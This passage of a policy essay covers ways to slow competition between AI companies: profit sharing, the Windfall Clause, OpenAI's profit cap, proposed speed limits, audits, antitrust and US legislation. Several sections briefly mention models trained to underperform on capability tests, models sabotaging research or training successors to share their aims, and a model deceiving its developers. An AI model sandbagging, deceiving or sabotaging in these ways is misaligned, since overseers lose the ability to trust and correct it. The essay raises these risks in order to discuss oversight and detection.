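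Donors can also reserve some of the money for companies that succeed after the first. The pneumococcal fund paid companies according to how much they promised to supply, and it still had $262 million when a third manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, qualified in 2019. Kremer and colleagues warn that when a product is still far off, saving money for later companies weakens the incentive to be first. This weaker incentive is a drawback for a donor who wants a vaccine as soon as possible, but it could be an advantage in an AI race.

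## Would companies slow down if winning were worth less?

If companies hurry because the winner would gain far more than its rivals, a smaller prize should slow them down. Several proposals would take money from whichever company wins, mostly to spread the benefits of AI. Whether they would also slow the race depends on what the losers get, because a company decides how fast to go by comparing what it would gain by winning with what it would get if it lost.

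### Halving the profits or halving the gap

Suppose the winner of a race between two companies will earn 100 and the loser 20. Careful development carries no risk of disaster, and a disaster would leave both companies with nothing. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning and expects to earn 60. If one speeds up, its chance of winning rises to 60%, and it expects to earn 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68 if there is no disaster. Speeding up therefore raises its expected earnings if the risk of disaster is below about 11.8%, because 68 × (1 − 0.118) is about 60.

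Now suppose a government takes half of all profits, leaving the winner with 50 and the loser with 10. A careful company expects 30 and a faster one 34, so speeding up still raises expected profit if the risk of disaster is below 11.8%. The threshold stays the same because the levy halves both what a company can gain by going faster and what it could lose in a disaster.

The companies could instead put half their profits into a pool and split it equally. The winner pays in 50, the loser pays in 10, and each gets 30 back, so they end up with 80 and 40. The total is still 120 and a careful company still expects 60, but a faster one now expects only 64. Speeding up pays only if the risk is below 6.3%.

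The table includes three other arrangements, calculated in the same way.

| Arrangement | Winner keeps | Loser keeps | Risk at which speeding up stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 100 | 20 | 11.8% |
| Levy on half of all profits | 50 | 10 | 11.8% |
| Pool of half of all profits | 80 | 40 | 6.3% |
| Pool of all profits | 60 | 60 | 0% |
| Winner alone gives away half | 50 | 20 | 7.9% |
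| No company may keep more than 60 | 60 | 20 | 9.1% |

Making winning worth less can slow the race only if it narrows the gap between winning and losing relative to everything the companies have at stake. In Gan's model, too, a flat levy would change nothing. But in the model, pooling half of all profits would reduce the prize from a half to a quarter of the total stake. Three rivals would then put 8.4% of their computing power into capability research instead of 50%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%. The effect would be smaller if the prize influences companies' speed less than Gan assumes.

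A levy could still slow companies in other ways. If speeding up cost 5 in extra chips, a company would pay that for an expected gain of 8, but not if the levy cut the gain to 4, unless it could deduct the cost from the levy. A levy also has more effect if a disaster would destroy things the levy does not tax, such as the owners' other businesses or their lives. If those were worth 60 to the owners, the levy would lower the risk of disaster they would accept from 6.3% to 4.3%.

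The company most likely to win has the least reason to join a pool. A company with a 90% chance of winning has an expected payoff of 92 without the pool and 76 with it. If the race carried a 30% risk of disaster, that company would gain by joining only if the pool cut the risk to about 15% or less. A company with an even chance of winning would lose nothing by joining, so companies should find it easier to agree before anyone has a clear lead.

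### The Windfall Clause

The best-known proposal for sharing the winnings is *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), which suggested that AI companies commit early to donating part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. If it made $5 trillion in profit when world output was $268 trillion, it would owe about $488 billion, or 9.8% of its profits.

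O'Keefe and colleagues wanted to help people who lose their jobs to AI, reduce inequality, keep society stable and strengthen the expectation that AI should serve everyone. They did not list slowing the race among their main motives. The clause would slightly narrow the gap between winning and losing, since a losing company would probably earn too little to owe anything. If the winner in the example gave up 9.8% of its 100, the acceptable risk would fall from 11.8% to 11.3%.

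A larger pledge could do far more, according to *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021). The paper adds the clause to the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader cuts safety to stay ahead of the runner-up. Suppose a company values a rival's success half as much as its own, and a donated dollar at 60 cents. If the winner donates half its profits, the company values winning at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 and a rival's victory at 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.55. Losing is then worth 69% as much as winning, up from 50% without the donation.

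A leader whose skill is only 0.1 above the runner-up's would then raise its safety level from 0.2 to 0.32. With a pledge of about 87%, it would choose complete safety. It would give away most of its winnings, but its expected payoff would rise from 0.2 to 0.65 because it would no longer face an 80% risk of losing everything.

This result depends on how much companies value the donations. If a donated dollar were worth nothing to them, a 50% pledge would make winning worth 0.5 and a rival's victory worth 0.25. The ratio would be the same as before, so the pledge would work like the flat levy. Companies might care more about the donations if they chose the causes themselves, but the public would then have less say over how the money was spent.

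### Who would sign, and who would pay?

Signing would have cost little when enormous profits seemed remote. O'Keefe and colleagues estimated that for a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, the promise would cost about $650 million in present value. At a 10% chance, the same calculation gives $6.5 billion. Companies that now tell investors they hope to automate AI research may consider their chances much better than 1%.

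A company that signed would also worry that rivals who kept all their profits could invest more. Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only if every competitor signs. No company would then risk being the only one to give money away, but a single company that refused, perhaps in another country, could block the arrangement. In their model, companies become more willing to sign as the race gets more dangerous, and they often remain willing after they learn who is ahead. A strong leader may refuse to join the simple pool, but in this model a large pledge makes the leader so much safer that it often still has reason to sign.

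The clause would be hardest to enforce when it mattered most. A company that earned several percent of world output could afford to fight it in court for years. O'Keefe and colleagues also worried that companies would use accounting tricks or refuse to pay. Rivals would have little reason to slow down today for a share of profits they did not expect to receive. A tax would be easier to enforce within one country and would not require companies' consent, but O'Keefe and colleagues thought a voluntary clause could start sooner and share the money internationally.

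### OpenAI's cap on profits

When OpenAI created its for-profit arm, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment (OpenAI, 2019). An investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit that controlled the company. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor, and Altman said in 2021 that the cap was down to "single digits", according to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*.

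A cap on investors' returns reduces the reward for winning only above the cap. Below it, investors gain as much from extra profit as they would in any other company. OpenAI's cap also sent any excess to its own nonprofit, so the organization as a whole could still receive the full profits from winning. OpenAI released ChatGPT while the cap was in place, so the cap did not keep it from competing.

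In a letter published by OpenAI (2025), Altman announced that the company would drop the cap. He wrote that it "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not when there were many. The example implies the reverse, since a single dominant company has nobody to race and a cap could slow it only by discouraging investment. Altman also had a practical reason. OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars, and perhaps eventually trillions, and investors could put their money into rivals that had no cap. A cap on one company mostly makes it harder for that company to raise money.

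Since October 2025, all of OpenAI's shareholders have held ordinary stock. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists stakes of 26% for the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and about 27% for Microsoft. The Foundation will also receive extra shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Those shares would take a little from the other owners, but far less than the cap would have.

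The 2025 agreements on the restructuring may affect OpenAI's speed more than the cap did. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they make safety and security decisions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety committee, testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. The campaign doubts that the committee is independent enough, because almost all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

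A cap or a profit-sharing pool reduces only the financial rewards of winning. According to Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principles* (2026), Altman wrote in April 2026 that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things". A founder who wants to decide how the world uses AI would still want to win after giving the profits away.

### A promise to help the leader

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". A year later, OpenAI added that it was willing to merge with such an organization even if its investors received nothing.

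This promise could slow a race without changing the prize, because the leader would no longer have to stay ahead of its closest rival. Suppose, in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, that companies consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, and that the leader's skill is 0.1 above the runner-up's and 0.5 above the third company's. If the runner-up drops out, the leader can raise its safety level from 0.1 to 0.5, which cuts the risk of disaster from 90% to 50%. The leader might also gain the runner-up's chips and researchers.

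But the promise could speed up the race before the trigger. If companies expected everyone to help whoever was ahead when the trigger came, being ahead then would be worth more. A company could avoid this by sharing its profits with those that helped it, which would combine the promise with a pool.

Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the promise still applies. The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) requires the company to publish the charter, and Not For Private Gain argues that the agreements also require it to adopt the charter as its principles. Yet Euronews found no such promise in *Our principles*, the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026. OpenAI also says there that it must be ready to update its positions as it learns more. In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm the promise and explain how it would carry it out.

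Even if OpenAI still stands by the promise, it would be hard to enforce, because OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival was careful enough and had a better-than-even chance of success. With several companies so close together, each could reasonably believe that the others should be assisting it.

### Owning part of a rival

Companies could also split the winnings by owning stakes in one another. If each company in the example owned a quarter of the other, the winner would receive 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 20 = 80 and the loser 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 100 = 40. These are the same payoffs as in the pool, but the companies would not have to trust the winner to pay, because each would already own its stake in the other.

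*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes a similar argument about control. If several companies and governments can jointly oversee one AI system, each has less reason to race to build its own. The paper also warns that such cooperation could turn into collusion at society's expense.

Some one-way stakes of this kind already exist. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI and will have access to its technology, including any AGI, through 2032 (Fortune, 2025). Google and Amazon have invested in other AI companies while building their own models. If one company in the example owned a quarter of its rival, it would receive 105 by winning and 45 by losing, and the risk above which speeding up was no longer worthwhile would fall from 11.8% to 7.4%. The rival's other shareholders would receive 75 if it won and 15 if it lost. This has the same effect as a flat levy, so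 they would have no more reason to slow down than before.

These investments also fund the race. Tech Policy Press' *Antitrust enforcement can deflate the AI bubble before the public pays* describes how cloud companies invest in AI developers, which then spend money on the investors' cloud services. A stake that gives a rival billions of dollars for chips may speed the rival up more than the shared profits slow the investor down. Google's investment in Anthropic has not visibly slowed either company, though nobody knows how fast they would have gone without it.

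Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in June 2026 that the public own half of the largest American AI companies. The companies would pay a one-time tax in shares, creating a fund worth about $7 trillion, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. For the existing owners, this would work like the flat levy, since they would keep half of whatever their company earned. But the fund would own half of both companies in the example, so it would receive 60 whichever one won. It would also have voting shares, and Sanders said Americans needed the ability to "slow it down".

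The bill could therefore slow the race by giving the government control over the companies, even though the tax alone might not. But seven presidential nominees would have great power over the whole industry, and a government afraid of losing to China could use its votes to speed up development. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. OpenAI has suggested giving the government a stake, but an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic called the idea a "political move" in Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). A stake without votes would not change OpenAI's incentive to win.

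### Merging the competitors

If the two companies in the example merged, their owners would receive 120 whichever team finished first, so neither team would have a financial reason to rush to beat the other. A merger that left two or three competitors would weaken the race but not end it. Gan found that having fewer rivals makes the race safer, as did Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, although other models give different results. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claim that consolidation improves welfare only "in some environments".

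A merged company would still compete with foreign developers, and with more chips and researchers. *Should there be just one western AGI project* warns that if the United States combined its companies to beat China, pausing might become politically harder, even with a larger lead. A single project might protect its models better against theft, but China might try harder to steal them.

A merger would leave customers with fewer alternatives and probably higher prices, and competition law might forbid it. The greater danger is political, because if one company controlled all of the country's most capable AI, a few executives or officials could gain enormous power. There would be no rival of similar strength to expose their mistakes or offer the company's researchers another job. Sharing profits would weaken the companies' incentive to race while keeping them separate.

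### Publishing every finding

Companies could also remove the prize by giving away what they discover. In Gan's model, companies that all publish their findings immediately go as slowly as they would under a common rule, because they reach each level of capability together and none can get ahead. The probability of catastrophe is then about half what it would be if the prize stopped rewarding speed but companies kept their findings secret.

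Publication has the larger effect because it also changes how each company weighs the shared risk. Each of the three companies counts only a third of the losses it risks when research is separate. When research is shared, a company's extra effort moves everyone forward, so it has to do three times as much to bring its own arrival forward by a month. That adds three times as much danger, which makes its own third of the losses equal to the whole loss from one company's extra month, so it chooses as the group would.

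Gan assumes that capability advances with the average of the companies' research efforts, so sharing findings doesn't reduce duplicated work in the model. In practice, researchers who could read all their rivals' results would waste less time repeating them. Progress could then be faster for the same spending, offsetting some of the slowdown. Companies would also have less reason to pay for research that their rivals could use for free. That is part of what slows them in the model, but it would reduce useful research as well as dangerous research.

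Real open releases are much more limited, since the developer of an open-weight model may keep its training methods and next model secret. A delay in publishing also restores part of the prize. With Gan's numbers, a three-month head start improves a company's odds against a rival by about 25%. Each company would gain by holding back its best findings while reading everyone else's, and an inspector would struggle to prove that a company had published everything. Anthropic's removal of evidence from METR's public report shows how reluctant companies are to help their rivals.

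Foreign companies could read the findings too, an effect Gan leaves out. If they published nothing in return, they could catch up with the American companies and then pull ahead in secret. The model also leaves out people who would use the findings to do harm. If Anthropic had published how to build Claude Mythos in April instead of withholding it, anyone with enough chips could have tried to copy it before software makers fixed the security flaws it could find. Companies could publish only their safety findings with less danger, but each would keep its lead in capability and its reason to race.

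## Would one speed limit for every company work?

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build the next one. In the essay announcing this, its CEO, Dario Amodei, recommended that the whole industry wait 60 to 90 days, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). The difference suggests how much more caution a company might accept if its rivals had to accept it too, though the comparison is rough because Amodei called the 14 days an experiment and may lengthen the wait.

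### Why would a company want a limit?

Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training for its next models from November to January at the earliest, to protect them better against theft and improve their alignment. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks matter that much only because the other companies keep working. If every company waited, none would fall behind, though each would start selling its next model six weeks later.

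In Gan's model, a month's delay costs a company eleven times as much when it waits alone as when every company waits. Executives would also find it easier to defend a delay to investors if the law required it.

A company that expects to pull far ahead has less reason to want such a rule, and no company gains much from a rule its rivals can secretly break. Any design therefore has to specify something an outsider can check.

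### Limiting how companies use their chips

The AI Futures Project set out four options in August and suggested starting with the simplest, a temporary pause on making frontier models more capable, including models that a company uses only internally. The government could enforce the pause by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. The group thinks this would need almost no preparation, but sees it as a stopgap until better rules allow training to resume.

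The second option would let training continue slowly. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. This would be a drastic change, since serving customers accounted for only about a fifth of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026.

Auditors with extensive access to the companies would check the shares. They would not have to judge whether each project was safety research, because companies would have to publish the code and results of everything they ran on the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that did capability research there would fund the work alone but share the benefits with its competitors. But companies might then keep their best code out of safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful.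 The AI Futures Project would start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it once the arrangement was producing safety research without too much capability research.

Some of the published safety work would still help companies build stronger models. The group assumes that this help would equal another 5% of computing power for capability research, bringing the effective share to 10%. In Gan's model, if three rivals cut their share from 50% to 10%, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 52%. By the paper's formula for arrival dates, the dangerous period lasts about 28 months instead of 18. If the safety work didn't help capability research at all, the probability would be 40% and the period would last about 33 months. Gan kept safety research at 5% of computing power, so the larger safety share should lower both probabilities.

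If the rule limits only the share of its chips that a company can use for capability research, a company that doubled its chips could double that research, so the companies would still have a reason to race to buy chips. Better algorithms would also keep speeding up progress. The AI Futures Project therefore wants the government to measure capabilities directly, for example with Epoch AI's index and some private tests, and adjust the shares if models improve too fast. A company might train its models to do badly on those tests. Auditors could look for this by giving the models extra training on the tested tasks, which should bring out hidden ability.

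Another drawback of a constant share is that most of the extra time comes while models are still fairly weak, when the danger is lower and the models are less useful for safety research.

### Making new models wait

Under the third option, companies could use a model to do AI research only if its training had ended at least nine months earlier. Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days is a shorter version of the same idea, and both are meant to slow recursive self-improvement.

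A fixed wait has a larger effect as progress gets faster. Suppose a company takes 360 days to build each new model. A 60-day wait would add at most 60 days, or 17%, because the company could keep working with its older models during the wait. If automated research later cut the building time to 15 days, the same wait could extend it to 75 days, five times as long. Anthropic's 14-day wait would extend it to at most 29 days, nearly double.

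People who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development would therefore lose little by accepting the rule if their forecast is right. The AI Futures Project lists two more advantages. The public could use a model before it began helping with its maker's research, which would give society time to respond. The rule would also delay when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims.

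Auditors would have to decide whether a given task counted as AI research. Anthropic's version lets safety and security staff use a new model immediately. The AI Futures Project would like similar exceptions but would drop them if companies abused them. It recommends either this wait or the limits on computing shares, but not both.

### Limiting the danger itself

Speed matters mainly because it affects the chance of a disaster, so the fourth option would limit that chance directly. Several outside assessors, each with the same access as an employee, would estimate the chance that a company's work would cause an existential catastrophe over a coming period. The government would average their estimates and require each company to keep its average below a maximum, such as 1% a month.

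If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month, the chance of catastrophe would reach about 40% after 17 months. The AI Futures Project admits that a 1% monthly limit is enormously high. For comparison, US aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight hours. The group chose 1% as an example, assuming that the United States could not slow down much further without losing its lead over China.

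A risk limit would reward any precaution that worked, including those that don't slow a company down. A company that caught its model trying to deceive its developers could withdraw that model instead of slowing all its research. Several companies could switch to safer algorithms that needed ten times as much computing power, because the switch would lower each company's estimated risk. A company with strong evidence of safety could go faster.

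Nobody can check the risk estimates against experience. If one assessor put the monthly risk at 0.5% and another at 2%, the choice between them would decide whether a company had to stop. Companies would press assessors for low figures. A government could also punish a company it disliked by favoring assessors who gave high ones, a realistic worry after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Limits on computing shares are harder to abuse in this way because they are the same for every company. The AI Futures Project prefers a risk limit if the government can run it well, but would begin with something cruder.

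The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes a softer conditional rule. The government would identify the kinds of automated AI research most likely to cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed one would get incentives to move computing power and staff into serving customers, building applications or making research safer.

### Amodei's plan

In September Amodei proposed three steps toward pacing. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

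In November he turned the first two steps into five principles for a federal law covering companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026) summarizes them in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Companies would have to assess the risks every time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers could block both releases and internal training. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory, and so would the wait before a company used a much stronger model to help build the next one. The last principle would stop a company from training or deploying a model above a given level of capability unless its safety and security had improved to match.

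This last principle makes pacing harder to distinguish from pausing. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes Amodei as urging federal pauses in training, although Amodei rejects a general pause. A company that reached a threshold before its safeguards were ready would have to stop that training, while its rivals could continue if their safeguards were ready.

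| Design | What it limits | How to measure it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All work on stronger frontier models | Computing power used to serve customers | Federal government |
| Computing shares | Capability research, to about 5% of computing power | Audits of computing use, and capability tests | Federal government, through outside auditors |
| Nine-month wait | Use of recent models in AI research | Date training ended, and records of each model's work | Federal government, through outside auditors |
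| Risk limit | Each company's chance of causing a catastrophe | Average of outside assessors' estimates | Federal government |
| Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait | Use of a much stronger model to build the next | Gain in capability, and days since training | Federal government, with help from embedded evaluators |
| Amodei's thresholds | Training and deployment of models whose safety lags behind | Tests of capability, safety and security | Government agencies or licensed testers |

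The 60-to-90-day wait is probably the easiest of these to start with, since it requires no estimate of risk and wouldn't affect most of a company's business. But it would do little if progress came mainly from more chips and human ideas.

### Who would check?

All of these designs, except perhaps the complete pause, require outsiders to see what companies do before they release a model. Embedded evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei thinks they are the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

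The comparison is imperfect because bank supervisors work for the government, and a bank cannot dismiss them. Anthropic invited its evaluators in and removed much of METR's strongest evidence from the report that METR published in the fall. Companies that choose and pay their own inspectors, and edit their reports, are still policing themselves. A law could fix this by giving evaluators the right to enter companies and requiring them to report to a public agency, even when the public could not see the evidence.

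The agency would then need enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized OpenAI's plan for federal testing because the plan would restrict companies only as far as the agency could keep up with them. The institute suggested that with only about five frontier companies, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. But the government would have to compete with those companies for experts.

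### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a term that Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". The signatories were Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

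1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they don't hack other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

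The accord sets no speed limit, adds no legal requirements and has no penalty for companies that break it. It does state that laws may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

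In Gan's model, the accord would not change the companies' speed, because an audit changes neither the prize nor the share of losses that each company ignores.

The accord could still make a later speed limit easier to enforce, because companies would already be used to outside auditors. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), but he did not say who would sit on it.

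### What may rivals lawfully agree on?

Under the accord, the companies will meet regularly to set safety standards, but US competition law restricts what they can agree on. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may slow down on its own, even after seeing a rival do so, and rivals may jointly ask Congress for a law. Rivals may usually share safety research and write technical standards together, because courts weigh the benefits of such work against any harm to competition.

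An agreement to release models later, or to do less research, is much riskier legally because it resembles an agreement between rivals to sell less, which courts condemn almost automatically. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for allegedly agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and they settled without admitting wrongdoing. A good motive may not protect the companies. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, though the society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

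The law could therefore treat two similar slowdowns differently. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed that developers pause whenever tests reveal sufficiently dangerous capabilities in a frontier model. If one company announced such a result and the others each decided independently to stop, they would probably be safe from prosecution, but they might not be if they had promised each other beforehand to stop. Yet that promise would assure each company that the others would stop too.

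Friedman's suggested exemption for safety agreements would solve this, but narrower methods already exist. Companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular agreement, but its answer does not stop private lawsuits. The Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor agreements between companies for national defense and gives those companies a defense against antitrust claims. Officials used it during the coronavirus pandemic to coordinate suppliers of medical equipment.

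The surest method is a law that sets the limit, because companies that obey it have not made an agreement with each other. Amodei wrote in September that some useful kinds of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. The legal risk is real for the agreements that would slow companies most, though a company can also use competition law as an excuse for doing nothing.

### Would the limit protect today's leaders?

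Rivals that ask for a common limit deserve some suspicion. In the two-company example, both companies earn more by going slow together, as members of a cartel do. Axios reported that Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. A speed limit would give the leaders longer to profit from each model before replacing it. Compulsory audits would also take a larger share of a small company's revenue than of a large one's.

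The strength of this objection depends on whom the rule covers. Amodei would apply his rule only to companies at or near the frontier. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the California bill SB 27 would cover developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. Anthropic spends that much on computing for future models in less than three weeks. A newcomer could grow large before the bill applied to it, and catch up while the leaders had to hold back.

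But once the newcomer reached the threshold, it could use only the same percentage of its computing power as the leaders, which would own far more chips. A percentage limit could therefore preserve the ranking of the companies it covered. A fixed maximum amount of computing power for capability research would not have this effect, though it would need regular adjustment as algorithms improved. The objection is a good reason to reject some designs, but it is not evidence that the companies are exaggerating the danger, since they could sincerely fear a disaster and also profit from the rule that prevents it.

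### What would people lose by waiting?

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the benefits, each year of delay would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented.

As a crude calculation, suppose people value a benefit 3% less for each year they wait. Delaying all of AI's future benefits by a year is then worthwhile if it reduces the chance of losing them permanently by about three percentage points. If the danger without a limit is 75%, almost any effective rule would be worthwhile. If the danger is only 5%, a one-year delay would have to remove more than half of it. The calculation is no comfort to someone who would die during that year, and it leaves out what a catastrophe would destroy besides AI's benefits. People who disagree about a speed limit may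 simply disagree about how dangerous AI is and how much a year of safety work would help.

Slowing the development of more capable models need not slow the use of AI. The AI Futures Project's 70% minimum would give customers much more computing power than they get now, and the Institute for Progress also wants to move resources toward applications. Hospitals and laboratories could probably find many more uses for today's models. But cures that require a stronger model would come later, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

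### Would China overtake?

The most common argument against an American speed limit is that China would not obey it. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at only four to eight months. It estimates that China would need longer than that, about a year, to catch up, because Chinese companies train their models partly on the answers of American models and use algorithms discovered in America. If American companies slow down, Chinese developers have less to copy.

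Under a speed limit, American companies would also have less for China to steal. None of them has security that can reliably stop a determined state, so if one raced to build a superhuman AI, China might have a copy soon afterward. If companies used a slowdown to improve their security, the United States could end up with a larger lead when it mattered most. This depends on whether companies would make those improvements and on how much Chinese progress comes from copying. If Chinese developers rely mostly on their own research, each month of an American slowdown would shorten the lead by almost a month.

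The limits on computing shares could use up even a full year, because in Gan's model they would add 10 to 15 months to the dangerous period. Slowing down before AI can automate its own research might also leave less time for a later slowdown, which could be more valuable.

The group answers that the United States could speed up again if China were about to take the lead. That would make the common rule conditional, like the clauses about less careful rivals in the companies' own policies. Officials would also have to know how good China's unreleased models were.

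Amodei would pair pacing with tighter controls on exports of AI chips to China, which could lengthen the time available. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three bills on export controls (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security), and finds Amodei's reasoning sound. Tighter controls might make the Chinese government less willing to cooperate, but they would also give the United States something to offer in an agreement.

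### Could the limit include China?

The AI Futures Project thinks China might slow down too, because its leaders also want AI to be safe. With an international agreement, a slowdown could last for years or even decades. The agreement would need stronger checks than a domestic law, since a government can hide data centers and tamper with equipment in ways that a company can't. Inspectors might need devices that monitor data traffic between chips. If the agreement collapsed, both countries could immediately turn large stocks of idle chips to capability research, and progress could be faster than if they had never slowed down.

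The two governments took a small step around President Xi Jinping's state visit in September, when the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed it. The hotline could help each side respond to an accident, but neither would learn much from it about how fast the other was developing AI. Days later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). For now, an American limit would have to begin without a Chinese one.

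### Where legislation stood in December 2026

Congress would still have to turn Amodei's five principles into a bill. Democrats will control both chambers from January, as Parekh notes. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) observes that many new members want strict AI rules but that President Trump, who prefers light regulation, could veto them. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so a strict speed limit would need many Republican votes.

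Public opinion might help win some of them. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September, 55% of respondents said it would be good to slow AI development. But agreeing with that idea is much easier than supporting a particular limit once its drawbacks are clear.

Congress also has to decide what states may do. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a draft by one Democrat and one Republican that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. The draft would also bar states from regulating AI model development for three years. Amodei and Mowshowitz want any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the election could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight, but expects differences between state laws to remain.

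California could act first. SB 27, which Senator Josh Becker introduced in December, contains versions of two AI Futures Project proposals. It would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers could use for frontier research. For a set period after any change to a frontier model, they also could not use it to automate their research, though they could still train it, test it, sell access to it or use it for safety and security. Both limits would take effect on April 1, 2027. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, who have advised one of the bill's sponsors, think the bill could meaningfully slow AI development.

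The bill has not passed, and a federal ban like the one in the House draft would probably block it. If the bill became law, it would show whether officials can tell capability research from other work, and whether companies that asked for a common limit will accept one that leaves out some of their competitors.

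## Can company rivalry bring public money to public-interest research?

A government can pay for research that companies neglect, whether or not it can make those companies slow down. Some of that money may even be a result of the race, if the sight of companies hurrying toward a dangerous technology persuades politicians to act. The argument has four steps:

1. Rivalry makes AI's power and risks visible.
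2. Governments respond by spending money.
3. The money pays for public-interest research, meaning research aimed at society's benefit or safety with results open to others, and not for the companies' own plans.
4. That research does good even if no company slows down.

Nobody appears to have published the whole argument, but several people have made parts of it. Axios' *Universities and nonprofits press Congress* (2023) reports that researchers asked for federal money to keep up with AI companies, and cites the Human Genome Project as an earlier breakthrough that government backing made possible. The Special Competitive Studies Project (2024), a think tank, bases its case for federal AI research on great-power competition with China.

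Other sources explain why the money should go to research outside the companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many of AI's potential harms fall on third parties, so companies have too little reason to pay for research that would reduce those harms. Klyman, Bao and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding Academia’s Role in Public Sector AI*, want governments to keep investing so that universities can lead public-interest research.

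### What the race makes visible

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic over its race with OpenAI is good evidence for the first step. His post announcing the resignation had 170 million views five days later, when Smith (2026) reproduced it in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*. Evan Hubinger's reply, in which he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, had 42 million.

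But rivalry also gives companies a reason to hide what they know, as Anthropic did with METR's evidence. The public can therefore learn that researchers are frightened but not why, which makes it harder for a government to decide what research to fund.

### The race for the human genome

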